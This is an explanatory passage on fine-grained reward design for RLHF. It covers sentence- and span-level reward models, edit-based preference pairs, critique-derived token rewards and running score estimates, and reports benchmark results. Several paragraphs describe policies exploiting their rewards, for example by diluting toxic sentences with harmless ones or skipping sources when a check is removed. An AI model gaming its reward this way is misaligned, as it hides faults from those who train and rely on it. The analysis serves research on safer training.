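The mean reinforces both the good advice and the dose, and the veto discourages both, but sentence scores separate the two. The last column is the sum of the scores from each sentence to the end of the reply, minus the total expected at that point. PPO usually counts later rewards like this because an early sentence can affect what follows. As a result, the advice about clothing gets a small penalty because the dose comes next. PPO can limit this by giving distant rewards less weight. With a factor of 0.95 per token, a reward 20 tokens later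 counts for 36% of its value.

Whole-response scores can still isolate the fault if the policy samples enough comparable replies. Suppose the replies in a group are identical except that half give the right dose and half the wrong one. The correct replies have a mean of 1.0 and the others 0.6, so the updates for the four shared sentences cancel out and only the dose changes. Real replies differ in many ways at once, which makes the cancellation slow and noisy. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes how to create closer comparisons by returning to a chosen point in a response and sampling new continuations from there. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) keeps GRPO's single score but gives more weight to tokens where a reward model's gradients predict that the update will help.

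### Separate reward models for separate errors

Much of the later work builds on *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023). For this study, crowd workers read a language model's answers to factual questions alongside reference passages. They marked each stretch of text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and each that was false or unverifiable. They also noted missing information.

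The researchers trained three reward models on these labels. One judges the relevance of each sub-sentence, meaning the text between commas or semicolons, and another judges the factual accuracy of each sentence. Both return +1 for "no error" and −1 for "error". The third gives the whole answer a score for completeness. The total reward, before the usual KL penalty, is

0.3 × (sum of relevance scores) + 0.5 × (sum of accuracy scores) + 0.3 × completeness

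PPO receives each reward at the last token of the text that the reward covers. The policy was T5-large, a small model even then. The researchers compared these rewards with those from an ordinary preference reward model.

| Training | Sub-sentences without a relevance error | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.05 |
| Preference reward | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.10 |
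| Three separate rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |

These figures come from the three reward models, which favours the policy trained on those models, but human annotators also found fewer errors of both kinds in that policy's answers. When annotators compared overall quality, they preferred the new policy in 30.5% of cases and the preference-trained policy in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. The lead is modest, but the preference-trained policy had learned from this same kind of overall judgement.

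The total is a sum, so strengths can still offset faults. A sentence with two relevant clauses and one false claim scores 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1. Correcting the claim would add a full point, so the reward strongly favors learning the correct claim. But if the policy can't produce the correct claim, including the false sentence scores slightly higher than leaving it out, if we ignore completeness and the KL penalty.

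Removing one reward model at a time shows how strongly the goals conflict. Without the accuracy model, the share of sentences free of factual errors fell from 82.5% to 64.0% on the development set, below the original policy's 73.5%, while relevance rose. The policy had learned to answer directly without using the passages. Removing the relevance model instead made answers about three-quarters longer, because the policy copied much of the passages.

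A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of location. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using a classifier's toxicity score. One version of the reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text. The other gave each sentence

toxicity before the sentence − toxicity after it

These differences add up to the first reward apart from a constant, so both versions favour the same texts and differ only in where in the text they give the reward. The worst toxicity score among four samples, averaged over prompts, fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards. Sentence rewards also reached low toxicity in fewer training steps and kept the text more fluent. However, the sentence version used a weaker KL penalty, and no text exceeded 48 tokens. In long texts, harmless sentences could be rewarded merely for diluting an earlier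 insult and so lowering the classifier's score.

### Rewriting the disliked passages

Developers can also build preference pairs from marked passages, without a reward model. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to highlight what they liked and disliked in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to difficult questions about a document, and to tick their reasons. The dataset's 277 responses contain 1,303 disliked passages and 145 liked ones.

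The same Llama model then revised each response from left to right, fixing one disliked passage at a time. A response with four disliked passages exists in five versions, and each revision is preferred over the version just before it. DPO trains on the difference between the two versions' log-probabilities, relative to a reference model. The text before the edit is the same in both versions, so its log-probabilities cancel exactly and the training signal starts at the edit. The log-probabilities of the text after the edit cancel only roughly, because that text follows different words in each version.

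DPO sometimes failed completely when the two responses in a pair were this similar. The researchers tried several losses and chose the one that performed best on validation data for each kind of pair. For all the pairs built from edits, they chose APO-down, a loss related to DPO that suits closely matched responses. They then compared the trained models by Elo rating.

| Training pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, language-model judge |
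|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 | 1355 |
| Two sampled responses, ranked by people | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and final rewrite | 1612 | 1617 |
| Successive edits, reduced to 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| Successive edits, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

The model trained on all the edits would beat the one trained on ranked responses about 73% of the time, based on the human ratings. But its lead over the model trained on complete rewrites was not statistically significant. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from repairing the responses rather than from isolating each repair.

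Each disliked passage yields one pair, whether it contains a vague phrase or a dangerous claim, so the method ignores severity. Like the edited pairs in Crome, these pairs can't train a reward model to let one harmful passage veto an otherwise excellent response, because each pair compares a response only with a repaired version of itself.

### Local scores from whole-response labels

Most preference datasets don't label individual passages, so some researchers try to infer local scores from judgements of whole responses. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) divide each response into short segments. A new segment starts wherever a language model is unusually uncertain about the next token, since later words in a phrase tend to be easier to predict than its first word. The reward model scores each segment and is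 trained with the standard Bradley–Terry loss, which compares the average segment scores of the preferred and rejected responses.

This reward model is therefore built to average the scores of a response's parts. Yin and colleagues chose the average after reading examples from their data, in which the preferred responses seemed better overall, and they say that other data may need another rule. A minimum could replace the average without new labels, though they did not test one.

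They trained a separate reward model for each unit size and used it to train a policy with 3.8 billion parameters. All three benchmarks in the table rate answers to open-ended requests.

| Unit scored | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 18.89 | 25.1 | 7.33 |
| Whole response | 27.05 | 31.3 | 7.46 |
| Sentence | 25.56 | 32.8 | 7.51 |
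| Segment | 31.05 | 34.0 | 7.65 |
| Token | 27.82 | 27.2 | 7.58 |
| Segment, scored by the whole-response model | 14.39 | 11.1 | 6.61 |

Scoring smaller units did not reliably help. A whole-response score did better than sentence scores on one benchmark and better than token scores on another. A token is often a fragment of a word, and its value may depend on later text that the reward model hasn't processed yet. In one example, the token-level model gave high rewards to only some letters of a word, and it kept rewarding tokens in sentences that merely repeated earlier ones.

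The last row shows that a developer can't simply run an existing reward model on partial responses. Doing so left the policy worse than before training, because the reward model had learned to score only complete responses.

Segment scores also needed careful scaling because their average and spread vary with position in the response. The researchers normalised each score by its position. With three simpler methods, the AlpacaEval score fell to between 17 and 20, about the same as the untrained policy's. That loss is much larger than the 4-point gain over a whole-response score, so when local rewards perform poorly, the cause may be the scaling rather than the idea itself.

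Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, define a sentence's reward as a change in a running score:

reward of sentence i = r(text up to the end of sentence i) − r(text up to the end of sentence i − 1)

If every sentence has the same fixed weight, the intermediate scores cancel and the total is the score of the whole response minus a constant. The model therefore learns a weight for each sentence, and the weights in a response add up to 1.

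The sentence-level reward model was 2.7% more accurate on RewardBench than a whole-response model trained on the same data. A policy trained on its sentence rewards won 58.5% of comparisons with a policy trained on whole-response rewards, but only 51.4% after an adjustment for length, so longer answers explain most of the advantage. A simpler version, which averaged the model's raw outputs at the end of each sentence, did worse than the whole-response model.

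Weights that add up to 1 bring dilution back, unless the model learns to give dangerous sentences more weight. But Qiu and colleagues designed the weights to favour a sentence when the text up to and including it is close in meaning to the full response, and this closeness has no particular connection with danger.

Both methods also miss whatever the annotators missed. If annotators overlooked an overdose in a reply, no sentence is penalized for it. Even if they rejected replies because of the overdose, a whole-response label constrains only the combined score, and many ways of dividing the credit fit it equally well. The reward model might therefore penalize the dose or some phrase that those replies happened to share.

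### Turning written criticism into rewards

Written criticism often states what is wrong and where. In *TEXT2GRAD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o reason about each response, write a critique, and quote good and poor passages based on that critique. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to produce both the critique and the quotations. During PPO training, each token receives +1 if it is in a good passage, −1 if it is in a poor one, and 0 otherwise.

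The table compares the method with PPO on a single score. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary matches one written by a person, and the code column shows the average share of programming problems solved on the first attempt.

| Training | Summaries, ROUGE-L | Code | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, one score per response | 0.262 | 62.5% | 32.4 |
| Text2Grad, labels without prior reasoning | 0.275 | 59.2% | 28.6 |
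| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1% | 34.7 |

When GPT-4o labelled passages without reasoning first, the policy did worse than ordinary PPO on code and on AlpacaEval, which suggests that rewarding the wrong passages can do more harm than giving a single reward for the whole response. Labelling more of the text didn't help either. When the labeller scored individual tokens, it marked about 70% of them, including many function words, and ROUGE-L fell to 0.196.

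The trained reward model misses many faults. It found 71% of the tokens that GPT-4o had labelled as part of poor passages in code, 43% in summaries and only 22% in general question answering. The researchers argue that precision matters more than coverage, because a reward with the wrong sign corrupts the update, while a missed token only makes the signal sparser. Their argument is sensible for weak phrasing, which comes up often in training. But a dangerous dose may come up rarely, and each time the reward model misses it, the dose gets a reward of 0, or +1 if the model includes it in a passage it rates as good.

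The formula also makes the penalty depend on the length of the marked passage. A three-token wrong dose loses 3 points, while 12 tokens of sound advice about rest gain 12. The most dangerous error in a medical answer may be a single misplaced digit, which would barely lower the score.

### A running estimate of the final score

If a reward model could estimate the final score at every token, a sudden drop in the estimate would point to a fault without anyone marking it. Ordinary reward models can't do this. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, cut pairs of responses in half and tested whether several such models could identify the half from the better response. Their accuracy was 48% to 60%, close to guessing.

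Nikulkov's method, temporally coherent reward modelling, adds two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss:

0.01 × sum of (score at this token − final score)² + 0.1 × sum of (score at this token − score at the next token)²

Training treats the second score in each bracket as a fixed target, so it moves the earlier score towards the later one. The first penalty is smallest, on average, when the earlier score equals the average final score over all the ways the response might continue. The second penalty leads to the same average one step at a time, and also reduces jumps between the scores of neighbouring tokens. The method needs no labels beyond the usual preferences. With a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on half-finished responses rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on complete ones stayed at about 93.5%. The smallest models improved much less.

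In one example, a user asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and the response gives 10 where 8 should be. The running score falls sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovers as later numbers are correct. Under a strict veto, the score would stay down whatever followed, so plotting the running score after a dangerous sentence could be a simple way to check whether later good content compensates for it. This one example isn't enough to show compensation, because the first drop may have been too large and the recovery may only correct it.

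A drop is also smaller when the fault was more predictable. Suppose a complete reply scores 6 with the right dose and 2 with the wrong one. If nine in ten replies that begin this way give the right dose, the running score should be 5.6 just before the dose, and the wrong dose lowers it by 3.6. If only half do, the running score is already down to 4, and the wrong dose lowers it by 2. The earlier text that made the mistake likely has taken part of the penalty.

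On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, a version trained on mathematics reached an average F1 score of 44.9. The best other model trained only on final answers scored 43.2, and a much larger process reward model trained on labelled steps scored 78.3. Drops in the running score therefore locate errors far less reliably than a model trained directly on step labels.

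Nikulkov also used the model inside PPO as both the reward model and the network that predicts reward, which cut peak memory by 27% and time per training step by 19% with no clear loss of quality. But the changes in score from token to token add up to the final score, so if the final score gives too little weight to a dangerous dose, the token scores do too.

### Sum or veto again

PPO adds local rewards together, so designers still have to choose between compensatory scoring and a veto for the whole reply. If a dangerous dose subtracts 5 points and each sound sentence adds 1, a reply with one dangerous dose and six sound sentences has a positive total.

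This matters less when training compares different ways of writing the same sentence. The wrong dose scores −5 and the right one scores 1, while the other sentences score the same in both cases, so they can't offset the fault however many of them are good. A sum of scores placed on the right sentences can therefore teach a policy to avoid a fault that a single average would have reinforced.

Summing the rewards is still a problem when the fault and the strengths are inseparable. In clear instructions for something dangerous, the same sentences earn points for clarity and lose them for harm, so the outcome depends on the weights. Best-of-N sampling has a related problem because it chooses between finished replies. Under a sum, the reply with six sound sentences and the overdose beats a safe reply with no useful advice.

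A developer could combine a veto with sentence-level penalties by setting every positive sentence score to zero when a reply contains a serious fault, and keeping the negative score. The five-sentence reply would then score 0, 0, 0, −5 and 0. Adding more sound advice could not raise its total, and the sentences about fluids and rest would not share the penalty for the dose. The developer would have to handle the baseline carefully, because subtracting an expected score of 0.4 would turn those zeros into mild penalties. False alarms would do as much harm as under any other veto. None of the methods above uses this rule.

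### Faults without a single location

Some harm comes from a combination of sentences. A reply to someone with flu might recommend the maximum dose of paracetamol in one sentence and a cold remedy that also contains paracetamol in another. Either sentence could be fine alone, but together they recommend an overdose. If each sentence's reward is the change in a running score, whichever recommendation comes second gets the penalty. Scoring each sentence in isolation misses the overdose, and a safety check on separate chunks can miss it too. The relevance and accuracy models that Wu and colleagues trained process the whole answer before scoring any part of it, so they could in principle detect such a pair.

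Omissions are hard to label at this level because there is no passage to mark. In the same study, 75% of the answers lacked information they should have included, and the researchers scored completeness only for the answer as a whole. A method that requires a quotation can label words that are not at fault. In an example from Text2Grad's paper, the critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's fear of rejection, but the passages labelled "poor" are "first time author" and "finding a good editor". Training would then discourage those words.

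A running score handles omissions somewhat better. If a reply about a fever never mentions the warning signs, the score can fall at the token that ends the reply. The penalty then makes the policy less likely to stop there. But this works only if the reward model detects that something is missing.

### The cost and reliability of span labels

Marking passages takes annotators little extra time. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, they needed 455 seconds to mark two responses and choose between them, compared with 419 seconds for the choice alone. The difference is presumably small because careful readers have already found the faults by the time they choose. Wu and colleagues report that marking passages and ranking answers each required about six minutes and $1.65 per question, but their annotators marked one answer per question and ranked four, so marking took more time and money per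 answer.

Machine labels are far cheaper. GPT-4o's labels for Text2Grad cost between $0.0016 and $0.0036 per response. Each Text2Grad training step was 9% to 11% slower than one of ordinary PPO.

People agree much more on whether a sentence contains an error than on where the error begins and ends. When two workers labelled the same 300 answers for Wu and colleagues, they agreed on 83% of sub-sentences for relevance, 92% of sentences for factual accuracy and 85% of answers for completeness. Agreement on exact boundaries was low, so the researchers turned the marked passages into labels for whole sub-sentences and sentences. The raw percentages overstate how well the workers agreed, because some matches occur by chance. With 75% of answers incomplete, two people labelling at random in that proportion would agree on completeness 62.5% of the time.

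CH-Wang and colleagues found that annotators agreed moderately on which response was better (0.47 after allowing for chance), but their agreement on which exact passages to highlight was negligible. Annotators had not been asked to mark every fault, so two people could highlight different problems and still accept each other's choices. An unmarked passage in the training data is therefore not necessarily sound. Several annotators may have to read a medical answer before the lack of a mark on the dose is good evidence that the dose is correct.

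LLM judges are worse at this task than one might expect from their overall ratings. *JuICE* (2026) tested them on cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 long responses to everyday requests, written for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Native speakers and two language models proposed errors, and the researchers kept the 7,470 that all the human validators accepted. A passage flagged by a judge counted as correct if the words it shared with a validated error made up at least 20% of all the words in the two combined.

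The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an F1 score of 0.51. It found 55% of the errors, and 46% of the passages it marked matched a listed error. No judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had spotted themselves. The six strongest judges found only 19% to 31% of cases of missing cultural context, the hardest category. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real errors, because the validated list is deliberately conservative. Judges may do better on dosing errors, because a tenfold overdose is less subtle than a cultural error.

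Vague boundaries explain only part of the difficulty. When the judges only had to decide whether a sentence contained an error, the best F1 score rose only to 0.57. Claude Opus 4.7 was right about 77% of the sentences it flagged, but it flagged only 24% of those with errors. Training a policy on its labels would rarely penalize sound sentences, but it would leave about three-quarters of the faulty ones unpenalized.
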